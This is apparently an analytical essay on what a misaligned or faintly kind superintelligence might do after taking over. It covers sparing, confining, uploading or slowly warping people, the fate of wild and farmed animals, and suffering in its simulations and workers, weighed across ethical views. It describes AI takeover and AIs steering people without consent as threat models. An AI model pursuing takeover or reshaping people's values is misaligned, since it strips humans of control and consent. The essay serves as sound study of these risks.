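The standard is demanding because there are many other ways to decide what someone wants. A man trying to give up alcohol might want a drink now but say, if the AI asks him, that he wants to stay sober. After an hour with his friends, he might say that what he really wants is to save his marriage, and after years of thought he might decide that the marriage was making him drink. An AI could act on any of these. Ruthenis suggests that an AI that cared only about what people want in the moment might copy everyone's mental state during an instant of bliss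 and fill the universe with frozen copies. Soares points out that a baby does not ask to grow up, so it is unclear whether an AI serving the baby's preferences would let it grow up.

Even people who tried to follow this standard might fail. Soares thinks humans who met an immature alien species would want to teach it the meaning of friendship, and would be tempted to bias their estimate of what the aliens would eventually want so that it included friendship.

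In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI could in principle have the goal of doing what people mean, so they do not think developers would have to list every human value to get this right. They say humanity might one day know how to build such an AI, but it would still need the right idea of who counts as humanity and what those people are trying to do. They think it matters more that the AI would let people correct it when they found a mistake, even if the correction greatly changed what it did.

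Some protections against slow, unwanted change are simpler than extrapolated volition. An AI could show people the likely end of a series of changes before offering the first, or keep some people unchanged and ask them every few years what they thought of those who had changed. Both would take few resources, but only an AI that did not want to steer people would have reason to use them.

### Where Soares moved

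Soares first guessed that an AI would leave people dead. He thought there were so many ways to "care" about weak creatures that most would not lead an AI to keep people even in an altered form. He had not tried to put a number on his confidence and was unsure whether it would be above 90%.

By the end of the exchange, he was somewhat more inclined to expect a misaligned AI to keep existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred. He accepted that otherwise random drives might commonly produce preferences about existing creatures, and thought this could plausibly support a chance of at least 1 in 1,000. He said he would think further about his position. He also thought an AI might confine people and then give them power before they were wise enough to use it.

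This shift would barely change an estimate of deaths under Greenblatt's definition, which already counts people as dead if an AI warps them badly enough without their consent. It matters more for suffering, because warped people, unlike dead ones, can be in pain.

Soares and Christiano still disagree about how many minds would want to help weak creatures in a way the creatures would find reasonable. They also judge success differently. Christiano asks whether people would find the result as bad as death, while Soares often asks whether they would have chosen it after becoming wiser. If the AI slowly made people calm and agreeable, with everyone's consent at each step, the result could pass Christiano's test but fail Soares's.

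## Wild and farmed animals kept alongside people

A slightly kind AI could ask people, but not animals, what they would accept. The fate of animals therefore depends on whether the AI cares about them at all and on where it keeps the people it spares.

### Animals on a spared Earth and in a shelter

If an AI left Earth intact for people's sake, wild animals would live on as a side effect. They would go on eating, playing and raising young, and also starving, catching diseases and being killed by predators. An AI that cared only about people would have no reason to change any of this.

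If the AI moved people into shelters and then let its factories boil the oceans, nearly all wild animals would die. Their deaths might be terrible, but no later generations would suffer. Suppose being boiled is ten times as painful as an animal's usual death, and the population replaces itself once a year. Ordinary deaths on an intact Earth would then cause as much pain in ten years as the boiling would, and they would continue for as long as the AI kept the planet habitable.

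Some wild animals would survive even in a sealed shelter, because people would bring them in. Rough figures in Tomasik's *How many wild animals are there?* (Reducing Suffering) imply between 10,000 and 10 million dust mites per person. Eight billion people could therefore share their shelters with up to 80,000 trillion mites, which is under 1% of the mites, insects and similar creatures now living in the world's soil.

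What happened to farmed animals would depend more on the people. If people on an intact Earth governed themselves and kept eating meat at today's rate, they would slaughter about 88 trillion land animals in a thousand years. An AI that guarded people but otherwise left them alone would allow this. Farming would be harder in shelters. According to Our World in Data, livestock make up 59% of the total weight of mammals and humans 36%, so sheltering today's farm mammals as well as people would require housing more than two and a half times as much living weight as sheltering people alone. If an AI supplied the meals, it would probably be easier to make them without animals.

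An AI that followed people's considered wishes might still neglect animals. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, compares an AI that follows only humanity's extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want after long reflection, with one that follows only men's. Women would do well under the men's AI only if men's extrapolated volition included enough concern for them. Animals would depend on humans in the same way, and Moret thinks their position would be worse, since people care most about those who resemble them. The usual reply is that if animals deserve concern, wiser people would want the AI to care about them. Moret accepts that this might happen but does not want animals' welfare to depend on it, and proposes extrapolating the interests of every creature that can feel.

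| What the AI spares | Wild animals | Farmed animals |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, for people's sake | Live and die much as they do now | People decide |
| People in shelters | Nearly all die | Few, unless people insist on keeping them |
| People as uploads | All die | None, unless a simulation includes animals that feel |
| Every creature | Depends on what the AI thinks is good for them | Probably no more farming |

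### How many animals there are

Most wild animals are very small. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) uses measurements from about 500 sites to estimate that the soil holds about 10¹⁹ arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders, mites and crustaceans. The range is from half to twice that number. Over 95% of these soil arthropods are mites and springtails, tiny relatives of insects. There are about 5 × 10¹⁶ ants.

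Nematodes, which are mostly microscopic worms, are even more numerous. Van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther estimate in *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios* that surface soils contain 4.4 × 10²⁰ of them, or about 55 billion for every person.

Even the numbers of familiar animals are uncertain. *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species* gives a median of about 50 billion wild birds but a mean of 428 billion, because the estimate has a long upper tail. Scientific American reports an estimate of almost 56 billion bats and 25 billion rodents, a total below Tomasik's range for all wild mammals. Researchers often count animals where they are plentiful, which pushes global estimates up. Rosenberg and colleagues had the same problem with arthropods, since most samples came from rich countries and from seasons when arthropods are abundant.

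| Group | Approximate number alive at one time |
|---|---|
| People | 8 billion |
| Farmed mammals and birds (2007) | 24 billion |
| Wild birds | 50 billion to 400 billion |
| Wild mammals | 80 billion to 1 trillion |
| Reptiles | 100 billion to 100 trillion |
| Amphibians | 100 billion to 100 trillion |
| Fish | 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion, or more |
| Soil arthropods | 10¹⁹ |
| Marine arthropods | 10²⁰ |
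| Nematodes | 10²¹ |

How many of these creatures can feel anything is much less certain. Few people doubt that mammals and birds can suffer, but the evidence for insects is mixed. Some observers have seen praying mantises keep feeding or mating despite severe injuries, but the insects might be suppressing pain rather than lacking it. The best-studied nematode has only 302 nerve cells. Tomasik gives nematodes less weight than insects but does not know how much they matter. Newly hatched fish may also feel less than adults, or nothing.

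### The argument from early death

Many animals have far more young than can survive. A cod may lay two million eggs, and if the number of cod stays steady, only about two of those eggs become adults. The rest die, many soon after hatching, when they starve or are eaten. If a typical short life contains little besides a painful death, most animals ever born have lives that are bad for them.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng made this argument in 1995, and the philosopher Oscar Horta and Tomasik later developed it. Horta used the cod to show how quickly small amounts of suffering add up. He supposed that a tenth of the eggs hatch, that the hatchlings have a 10% chance of being able to feel, and that each one that can feel suffers for ten seconds before dying. Two million eggs then produce 200,000 seconds of suffering, or about 2.3 days, for every two cod that grow up.

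Ng also offered a mathematical argument. He assumed that enjoyment rewards animals for success and suffering punishes failure, and that both use up something the animal needs, such as energy. He also assumed that each extra unit of cost produces less feeling than the one before. Let *f*(*C*) be the amount of feeling that a cost *C* produces, and let *n* animals fail for each one that succeeds. Natural selection then favours the costs of enjoyment, *C*ₑ, and suffering, *C*ₛ, that make

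*f*(*C*ₑ) + *f*(*C*ₛ)

as large as possible while keeping *C*ₑ + *nC*ₛ fixed. Suffering is multiplied by *n* because more animals bear its cost. Ng concluded that total suffering, *nf*(*C*ₛ), would exceed total enjoyment, *f*(*C*ₑ).

Twenty-four years later, Ng helped to correct this in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019), which showed that the conclusion does not follow from those assumptions. When more animals fail, signalling failure through suffering uses more resources, so natural selection favours less suffering in each animal. Whether this makes up for the larger number of animals that suffer depends on the exact shape of *f*.

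| Feeling grows with | Suffering of each failing animal, compared with the enjoyment of a successful one | Total suffering compared with total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| The cube root of cost | One third | Three times as much |
| The square root of cost | One ninth | Equal |
| Cost to the power of two thirds | One eighty-first | One ninth as much |

All three curves flatten out as Ng assumed, and nobody knows which of them, if any, describes real animals. In a talk on the paper, Groff stressed that the correction does not show that enjoyment outweighs suffering. The correction also does not affect the simpler argument from early death.

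*Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026) gives good reasons to doubt that animals that nearly always die young probably suffer little, a conclusion some readers reached by taking the correction further. An adult mayfly lives for a day or two and may have little use for pain that teaches it to protect its legs. But a baby sea turtle that survives will need its flippers for decades, and every turtle that reproduces was once a baby, so there is no evolutionary advantage in delaying pain until the most dangerous weeks have passed. Hunger cannot fade just because it is common, since an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. An animal in constant pain from parasites can often still breed, whereas one in constant bliss would probably neglect to eat.

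### The case for happier wild lives

*Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (Browning and Veit, 2023) argues that pessimists count the pains of wild animals carefully and mostly ignore the pleasures. Hunger is unpleasant, but eating is pleasant, and so is curling up in a warm den after being cold. Young animals play, and birds seem to enjoy singing, since their brains release natural opioids when they sing. Browning and Veit also suggest that simply being alive may feel mildly good, because an animal that enjoys its life has more reason to protect it.

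Deaths in the wild may often be less painful than they look. Predators usually kill quickly so that their prey cannot escape, and even a slow kill tends to take only minutes. Fear can also dull pain. Rats that have just met a cat react less to painful stimuli, and a drug that blocks opioids reverses the effect. The explorer David Livingstone described feeling dreamy while a lion was mauling him, but other survivors of attacks report terror and extreme pain.

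Browning and Veit's most interesting reply uses Horta's own cod example. The two survivors live for about 16 years each, or 11,680 days between them. If each day is only a thousandth as good as the hatchlings' dying moments are bad, the survivors' lives are equivalent to 11.7 days of the most intense pleasure, against 2.3 days of the most intense suffering for the hatchlings. Browning and Veit say the pleasure is more than eight times the suffering, but by their figures it is about five times.

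The result is sensitive to its assumptions. Suffering outweighs pleasure if each hatchling suffers for a minute instead of ten seconds, which raises total suffering to nearly 14 days, or if hatchlings feel as much as adults do, which raises it to 23 days. The example still shows that most individuals could have bad lives while the total was good, because the few survivors live so much longer. Browning and Veit leave open which way the total goes, and they want researchers to measure the welfare of wild animals species by species.

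### How the weight of insects changes the total

For someone who adds up all welfare, the value of a preserved Earth can depend almost entirely on how much each very small animal counts. In a hypothetical case, 8 billion people and a thousand trillion fish have good lives, and each fish counts for a thousandth of a person. The 10¹⁹ insects and other arthropods in the soil have lives as bad as the others' are good.

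If one person's good life counts as 1, people add 8 billion to the total and fish add 1 trillion. Arthropods subtract 10¹⁹ times the weight given to each one. The total is positive only if an arthropod counts for less than about a ten-millionth of a person.

Reasonable weightings fall on both sides of that line. One could weight animals by brain size or count each animal equally. Tomasik prefers something in between, such as the square root of brain size. The table uses body mass as a rough substitute for brain size.

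| How the arthropods count | Weight of each, with a person as 1 | Arthropods' contribution | Total for the planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 0 | +1 trillion |
| By mass | 1 in 750 million | −13 billion | +1 trillion |
| By the square root of mass | 1 in 27,000 | −370 trillion | −369 trillion |
| Equally with people | 1 | −10 million trillion | −10 million trillion |

If the arthropods' lives were slightly good instead, the two negative totals would become positive. So human welfare barely affects the total unless very small animals count for almost nothing. An AI that added up welfare this way could decide whether to preserve Earth without giving much weight to the people on it.

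### An AI that counts every creature

Kindness to every creature may not be safer for people than kindness to humans alone, because people are a tiny minority of creatures. Nematodes are the most numerous animals, so an AI that counted all creatures nearly equally might build the nematode paradise described in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*.

If such an AI divided Earth's land equally among every person and soil nematode, humanity as a whole would get about 2,700 square metres, less than half a football pitch. If each person counted as a hundred nematodes, humanity would get about a quarter of a square kilometre. People would do much better if the AI divided a billionth of everything it could ever reach among the same creatures. If it could reach 4 billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, equal shares would give humanity about seven stars. The danger to people is greatest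 early on, when Earth is most of what the AI has and nematodes already live in its soil.

It is also unclear what conditions would be best for nematodes. Van den Hoogen and colleagues found the largest share of soil nematodes, 38%, in sub-Arctic regions, so the AI might favour cold, wet ground with few people on it. But nematodes occupy every level of the soil food web, and some eat other nematodes. Others, such as hookworms, live in people's intestines and feed on their blood. An AI that gave a hookworm and a child nearly equal weight would have to find somewhere else for the worms to live, or conclude that the many worms in a child's gut together mattered more than the child. And if nematodes feel nothing, displacing people for their sake would benefit no one.

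### Taking the pain out of nature

An AI that cared about animals' suffering might keep the forests but change how the animals in them live. Browning and Veit describe proposals that range from vaccinating wild animals and feeding them in hard winters to removing parasites, altering predators so they no longer hunt, and redesigning all animals' nervous systems so none suffer.

A superintelligence might be able to supply the energy needed to watch over wild animals. If watching over one soil arthropod took a millionth of a watt, watching over all of them would take 10 trillion watts, about half of what civilisation uses today. The greater difficulty is that the parts of nature depend on each other. If a cod laid two million eggs that all survived, and half the offspring were female and did the same, the cod would have two trillion grandchildren. An AI that prevented early deaths would therefore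 have to prevent nearly all births. Animals that felt no pain would need some other warning of injury. Deer without wolves would starve unless something limited their numbers.

Browning and Veit fear that large interventions would destroy pleasures nobody had noticed. For example, a fox that no longer hunts might miss hunting. A superintelligence trying to protect those pleasures would make fewer such mistakes than people would. One that only wanted to remove pain might not look for them, and might sterilise every animal. Browning and Veit point out that it is better to eliminate the causes of suffering than the animals that suffer, because the animals can then live good lives, but this matters only to an AI that values good lives.

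### What different views conclude

On a suffering-focused view, leaving Earth intact could be one of the worse ways to keep people alive. Even if Browning and Veit are right that pleasure outweighs pain in the wild, on this view the contentment of the surviving cod does not make up for the agony of the hatchlings that died. Shelters without farms would contain far less animal suffering, and an Earth that the AI had carefully edited might contain even less. Someone with this view need not want the biosphere destroyed. *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* points out that uncertainty and the inability to undo a mistake are strong reasons against drastic action, even for a person convinced that most wild lives are bad.

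Someone who cares mainly about human survival would consider keeping people in shelters as good an outcome as leaving the Earth intact, if everyone lived. Wild animals would matter to them because people love those animals or would be unhappy without them. They might prefer to ask the AI for less, because insisting on saving the forests could lose people the shelters as well.

A conservationist who values species and wild places for their own sake would see the shelters as a catastrophe, even if every person were safe inside. The AI could reduce the loss by also keeping some animals in captivity, which *How Should We Help Wild Animals Cope with Climate Change?* treats as a last resort for saving the Iberian lynx from extinction. Keeping five hundred of each of the world's roughly 6,500 mammal species would mean about 3 million animals, far fewer than the billions that people now farm. But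 captive lynx would no longer hunt rabbits across open country, and that hunting is part of what many conservationists want to save. For the same reason, they would object to an Earth edited to remove pain, whereas someone with a suffering-focused view might think it the best outcome.

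## How much suffering the cases add up to

The number of minds that could suffer depends greatly on how an AI might keep people. The table compares the main cases, using Greenblatt's rough estimates of the share of resources where he gave them.

| Case | Why the AI keeps anyone | Share of its resources | Who survives | How they live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded Earth | Concern for living people, or payment | Probably under a billionth | Eight billion people and the wild animals | People largely as they choose, animals much as now |
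| Shelters | Weaker concern, or smaller payment | Less than for an intact Earth | Up to eight billion people, few animals | In comfort or neglect, depending on the motive |
| Uploads left alone | Very weak concern | Perhaps a trillionth, or less | Up to eight billion people, plus any copies | Freely, or under a dictator who never dies |
| Scans for sale | Payment | Perhaps a trillionth, or less | Perhaps a few thousand people | As the buyer decides |
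| Wishes granted | A desire to give people what they ask for | A small fixed budget | Everyone, until someone wishes otherwise | Anywhere from delight to torment |
| Human-like creatures | A drive for approval | Part of Earth | No people | In constant excitement, with little choice |

Giving people fewer resources does not limit how many could suffer. Keeping eight billion people alive in their bodies might take about 100 trillion watts. At 20 watts per mind, the same power could run 5 trillion uploaded minds, or 625 for each person alive today. An AI that kept only a few thousand brain scans could therefore lead to more miserable minds than one that spared everyone, if it or whoever bought the scans made enough copies.

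The table also leaves out almost everything the AI does. In each case, the AI uses nearly all its resources for other projects, and those projects might also contain minds.

### Where an indifferent AI would cause suffering

In 2014, Tomasik doubted the common assumption that an AI that killed all life on Earth would at least end suffering, because the AI would probably create a great deal of digital life. He thought its scientific simulations could contain a lot of suffering, and that the minds working for it might suffer too.

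An AI might want to understand brains, ecosystems and alien civilisations. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them step by step. If brains and ecosystems are like this, the AI might have to simulate them in large numbers and fine detail, and it would have no reason to dull any pain in the simulations. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes an AI that creates conscious simulated people, puts them in various situations to study human psychology, and then destroys them. An AI might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how likely it was to meet other civilisations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds *mind crime*.

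Physics limits how detailed such simulations could be. Tomasik doubts that a computer smaller than a planet could reproduce every physical event on that planet. Even a supercomputer simulates a single protein folding far more slowly than it folds in a cell. He expects an AI to simulate most of a planet roughly and save the detail for the parts that matter, such as the cells of any living things. This would take far less computing but might not reduce the suffering much, since animals' brains could be among the parts simulated in detail.

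The AI's workers might suffer too. A robot building a factory on an unfamiliar planet has to avoid danger and notice when things are going wrong. If it does this roughly as animals do, it might feel something like fear or stress. The AI could switch off a robot's pain when it interfered with the robot's work, but Tomasik thinks an intelligent robot might still be distressed at failing in its task.

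Sotala and Gloor add a reason why such workers might have little happiness to make up for this. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escape in the case of fear, while joy encourages play, which builds skills and friendships over time. An AI that gave its workers everything they needed might have little use for play, so it could build workers that felt fear but no joy. This is speculative, because the theory describes human emotions and nobody knows which kinds of machine could feel anything.

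Once the factories were running, they might contain hardly any suffering. Tomasik imagines simple machines repeating a fixed process, with few accidents and no hunger, predators or conflict. He largely agrees with the philosopher Susan Schneider, who points out that people need conscious attention mainly for unfamiliar tasks. An experienced driver can follow a familiar road without thinking about it. A superintelligence might find almost everything familiar, so most of what it built might feel nothing. It would still need some supervisors, and Tomasik expects it to devote at least a few planets' worth of computing to research and planning.

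The main exception is an AI whose goal itself requires complex computing. For example, an AI that wanted endless new games would have to keep running the players, whereas one that wanted paperclips could leave each paperclip alone once it was finished.

### Tomasik's scores

Tomasik also guessed how much suffering would result from a typical rogue AI and from one with human-inspired goals, which is his closest equivalent to a future under human control. He described the numbers as made up, and the units are arbitrary. The table includes totals that he did not calculate.

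| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker minds and parts of the AI's own software | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that people would consider crazy | −10 | Not scored |
| Wild and simulated nature | Not scored | −3 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | Not scored | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | Not scored | −15 |
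| Making the physical universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | Not scored | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228 |

Human empathy makes the experiments less painful in this comparison, but human goals require many more minds. The −100 for valued simulations could come from a minority of unpleasant ones, because people might run so many simulations that the suffering in that minority added up. Examples include violent games with conscious monsters, or a simulated party where spiders on the ceiling are eating insects that can feel.

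The totals are close, and small changes can reverse their order or widen the gap. If the score for valued simulations were −50, the human-inspired AI would do better, at −178. If neither AI could enlarge the universe, the rogue AI would do much better, at −110 against −158. A rogue AI that wanted less of something, such as cancer, might try to shrink the universe. Tomasik guesses that this could change its score for enlarging the universe from −100 to +50, for a total of −60. The scores are therefore useful as a list of possible causes of suffering, but they give no good reason to prefer either future.

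A slightly kind AI would start with about the same scores as the rogue AI, because it would spend nearly all its resources on the same kinds of project. If it cared slightly about every creature that can feel, and this made its experiments as humane as the human-inspired AI's, its total would improve from −210 to −190. If it instead slightly preferred human-like minds, and ran a fifth as many of the simulations that people would value, its total would worsen to −230.

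Even if humans controlled AI, they might not try to prevent suffering. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) warn that an AI aligned with society's present values could make society's moral failings permanent. Sotala and Gloor consider a future in which people tell the AI to give everyone alive a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. They think some owners would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty.

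People may also do better than this. Sotala and Gloor cite an argument that people who allow cruelty are usually lazy rather than evil, since they farm animals for meat and might stop once they could grow it more cheaply without animals. They also cite Shulman's argument about civilisations that deliberately create pleasure or suffering. If both take the same energy to produce, and slightly more people want to create pleasure, there could be more happiness than suffering. On a suffering-focused view, however, the extra happiness would not make up for the suffering.

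### AIs that are almost right

An AI that gets human values mostly right, called a near miss, might fill galaxies with human-like minds and make them miserable by mistake. Tomasik developed this worry in a later essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He notes that this suffering would be a by-product, so it would be much less intense than if the AI were trying to cause it.

In a more extreme example, a computer error reverses the AI's goal, so that it tries to bring about whatever people most want to avoid. An AI that understood human values better would then do more harm. Tomasik hopes this example is unrealistic, but a similar error happened on a smaller scale in 2016, when a staffer on Hillary Clinton's campaign meant to call a fraudulent email "illegitimate" and typed "legitimate". The nearly correct reply helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account, whereas gibberish would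 have done no harm.

A simple calculation shows why someone concerned about suffering might worry about such errors. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the physically possible suffering. Giving the AI a goal of preventing suffering could remove at most that millionth, while a reversed goal could produce the maximum possible amount. If the chance of reversal were more than about one in a million, adding the goal would do more harm than good on average. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic. He thinks it is probably quite good for people who can study such problems to be concerned about suffering, but he is less sure about writing that concern directly into an AI.

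The risk of a near miss is greatest when alignment partly succeeds, so more alignment research could raise or lower that risk, depending on how much progress researchers have already made.

But near misses may not cause more suffering overall. An AI that had learned most human values might avoid creating people in the worst agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have no objection to torture in a useful experiment. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand what makes a mind conscious, and so create fewer conscious minds than people would. Tomasik had no firm view about which kind of AI was worse.

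An AI could also learn a human value that people later regret. Sotala and Gloor point out that in Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause "improper" dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to such old moral rules could leave people in pain it could easily relieve.

A slightly kind AI is only partly a near miss. If it devotes a billionth of its resources to human-like minds, and nothing else it does involves such minds, a mistake about how to treat them affects only that billionth. The mistake could do much more harm if the AI's interest in such minds also shaped its other projects.

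### The share that goes to people

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, shows how little the preserved people might contribute to the total. Let *f* be the share of resources that goes to them. Let *p* be the amount of suffering per unit of resources among them, and *q* the amount per unit everywhere else. Total suffering is then

*T* = *fp* + (1 − *f*)*q*.

The preserved people account for most of the total only if *fp* is larger than (1 − *f*)*q*. When *f* is a billionth, *q* must be less than about a billionth of *p*, so the rest of the AI's territory would have to be almost free of suffering.

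Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that one star could support 10²⁵ minds. If an AI ran that many and just one in a million billion was miserable, there would be 10 billion miserable minds, more than in a reserve where all eight billion people were miserable.

The next table gives examples with *f* at a billionth. A score of 1 is the suffering that would result if the AI used the people's whole share to run miserable minds. Unless otherwise noted, the AI also uses a millionth of its other resources to run equally miserable minds, which adds 1,000 to the score.

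| What the AI does | Suffering among those kept | Suffering elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps nobody | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Keeps people in comfort | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000.01 |
| Keeps people in misery | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Keeps people in misery, but prevents a tenth of the suffering elsewhere | 1 | 900 | 901 |
| Keeps people in comfort, but doubles the suffering elsewhere | 0.01 | 2,000 | 2,000.01 |

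On these numbers, making the reserve comfortable rather than miserable changes total suffering by about a tenth of one percent. A small change in how the AI treats its other minds changes the total far more.

The reserve would matter much more to total suffering if Tomasik is right that the AI's factories would feel nothing, and if the AI needed few detailed simulations. Suppose the AI used only a trillionth of its other resources to run miserable minds. Suffering elsewhere would then be 0.001 times the suffering in a miserable reserve, so keeping people in misery would raise the total about a thousandfold.

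Faint kindness could reduce the suffering elsewhere if it covered every creature that can feel. An AI might have two equally good designs for a worker robot, one of which feels pain. An indifferent AI might choose either, but even the faintest concern would lead it to choose the painless one. If it valued preventing pain in all its workers at a billionth of everything else it wanted, it would also give up a ten-billionth of those other things for a painless design, but not 1%. The benefit would depend on how much of the suffering the AI could prevent by giving up so little, which nobody knows.

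An AI that cared only about humans would have no such reason to protect other minds. Sotala and Gloor list this narrow concern as one way that both workers and simulated creatures could suffer. Faint kindness could add to the suffering. An AI that liked human-like minds might use them for work that an unfeeling program could do equally well. One that wanted to please the people in its reserve might test its plans on conscious simulations of them, and some of those simulations would suffer.

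Christiano's version of kindness, concern for what existing weak creatures want, would probably help. A simulated person who wants the pain to stop is an existing weak creature, so the AI would have a reason to stop the experiment or to avoid creating that person. A taste for human company or approval would give it no such reason and might lead it to create more minds that could suffer.

All these sums assume that nobody causes suffering for its own sake. An AI or human ruler that devoted a thousandth of its resources to cruelty would add a million to each total in the table. The LessWrong post *P(s-risks to contemporary humans)* gives reasons to think that misalignment is much more likely to kill the people now alive than to subject them to vast suffering. It also lists spiteful goals, near misses in alignment and human misuse of an obedient AI as ways they could suffer, and leaves the overall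 probability uncertain.

### Less capable AIs

*Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that if a misaligned superintelligence is going to win, people should hope it is a very powerful one. A very powerful AI might kill everyone within hours or days, before most people understood what was happening. A weaker one would have to fight a long war with cruder methods.

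A weaker AI might also need people afterwards. The post compares this to factory farming, which exists because people cannot yet make meat as cheaply without animals. An AI without good enough robots might use people as workers, or study them because it could not otherwise predict human behaviour. If it had a distorted liking for something human-like, it would have to satisfy that with real people, much as breeders have given dogs shapes that cause them pain. A more capable AI could make a substitute. The worst case would therefore be an AI that can defeat humanity but still needs humans.

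This is a good argument about people alive at the time, but a weaker one about total suffering. Someone objected that it would not apply to an AI that wanted people to suffer. The reply was that a weak AI of that kind would eventually become a strong one, so the period in between would make little difference to the total. The same could be true of other AIs. Eight billion people suffering for ten years would add up to 80 billion years of suffering. If 10²⁵ minds lived around a star and only one in a hundred trillion was miserable, they would add more than that in a single year. The post also acknowledges that the substitutes a powerful AI made might suffer too.

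Even for people alive at the time, the argument applies only if the AI succeeds in taking over. A weak AI that tried and failed could frighten people into preventing later attempts. According to the post, this is the strongest objection to its practical conclusion that delaying an alignment failure is worthwhile even if the failure is inevitable.

### Whether the AIs' lives could be good

So far, these comparisons have mostly counted suffering. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett argues that AIs that do not share human preferences might still have valuable lives. A person can get satisfaction from a luxury watch, and an AI might get as much from a paperclip. On a total utilitarian view, which seeks the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering, the AI's satisfaction would count as much as the person's.

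Barnett thinks such AIs are likely to be conscious. Octopuses and humans seem to have evolved consciousness separately, which suggests it arises fairly easily in complex minds. The leading theories of consciousness also describe it in terms of how a system processes information, and AIs might process information in similar ways. He adds that few people are utilitarians, and that when people create conscious creatures other than children, they usually do so for some purpose other than increasing happiness, such as eating them. He therefore finds it unclear whether a universe run by humans would contain more happiness than one run by AIs. He does think alignment would clearly benefit the people now alive.

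Greenblatt replied that Barnett was focusing on the wrong source of value. An agent that deliberately uses computers to create the best possible lives could produce far more happiness than would arise by accident among minds doing other work. Suppose minds designed for happiness had 1,000 times as much of it per unit of energy as worker minds. An agent that used 1% of its energy on them would create about ten times as much happiness as the workers running on the other 99%. The most important question is therefore whether humans or AIs would be more likely to create such minds on purpose.

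Greenblatt expects humans who think carefully about ethics to move towards views like his, but is less confident that AIs would. Training might give them complicated and distorted values, and he thinks they would probably care more about causing certain outcomes than about their own experiences. Barnett answered that an AI that made itself happy for selfish reasons would add just as much to the total as one that made others happy. Greenblatt agreed that selfish happiness counts, but thought selfish agents would create far fewer happy minds because they would not want to create more.

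In the comments under *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, alignment researcher Rohin Shah used a simple model to explain why replacing human values should worry anyone who holds some of them. Suppose there are a million possible values, and humanity has 1,000 of them, including yours. An aligned AI that weights humanity's values equally gives yours a thousandth of the weight, while a misaligned AI that draws its values at random from the same million gives yours a millionth on average. Barnett replied that future generations of humans will also have different values. Shah thought he had much more in common with future humans than with an AI.

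Barnett gives good reasons not to assume that a universe full of AIs would be worthless. His case that it might be as good as a human one is weaker, because it depends on AIs being at least as inclined as people to create happy lives. His arguments for AI consciousness also apply to suffering, since an AI that enjoys success might be miserable when it fails.

### Verdicts by ethical view

The three futures look very different depending on whether someone wants to minimise suffering, maximise total well-being, or benefit particular people.

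| View | Indifferent AI | Faintly kind AI | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused | Depends on its simulations and workers | Better or worse, mainly through its effect on other minds | Uncertain, with more empathy but probably more minds |
| Total utilitarian | A vast loss, unless the AI creates happy minds | Nearly the same loss, unless its kindness reaches other minds | Probably best, if people create many good lives |
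| Person-affecting, about people now alive | Terrible, because everyone dies | Much better if people live well, perhaps worse if they are miserable | Best for most people |

Someone with a suffering-focused view has no general reason to prefer a faintly kind AI to an indifferent one, though they might want a particular AI to be kinder if its concern would make its experiments painless. A preference for an empty universe doesn't decide between the two either, because an AI that killed everyone would fill the universe with its own projects. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) also discusses people who think the world would be better without humans, most of whom reject killing as a way to get there.

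For a total utilitarian, eight billion survivors would make almost no difference to the total amount of wellbeing. Torres reports an estimate that the universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ people, most of them digital. Parfit thought the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of 99% of people, because the survivors could rebuild and have a great many descendants. People confined permanently to a small reserve could have far fewer, so a total utilitarian would see their survival as much closer in value to extinction than it sounds.

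A total utilitarian might also accept a lot of suffering in exchange for more happiness. Sotala and Gloor mention an estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. A superintelligence that took this literally might use robots that suffer if designing ones that don't would take longer.

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. If only people alive at the time of the takeover count, whether the AI spares them and how it treats them matter more than anything it does in distant galaxies. Torres, who is sympathetic to a similar view, says that killing over eight billion people would be almost unimaginably terrible even if the loss of future generations did not matter.

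Some person-affecting views also count the misery of minds that do not yet exist. Sotala and Gloor describe the idea that failing to create a happy person harms nobody, while creating a miserable person harms that person. By this standard, creating happy minds would not count in a slightly kind AI's favour, but each miserable mind it created would count against it. Someone who held this view could be glad the AI had spared their family and still think it had made the universe worse.
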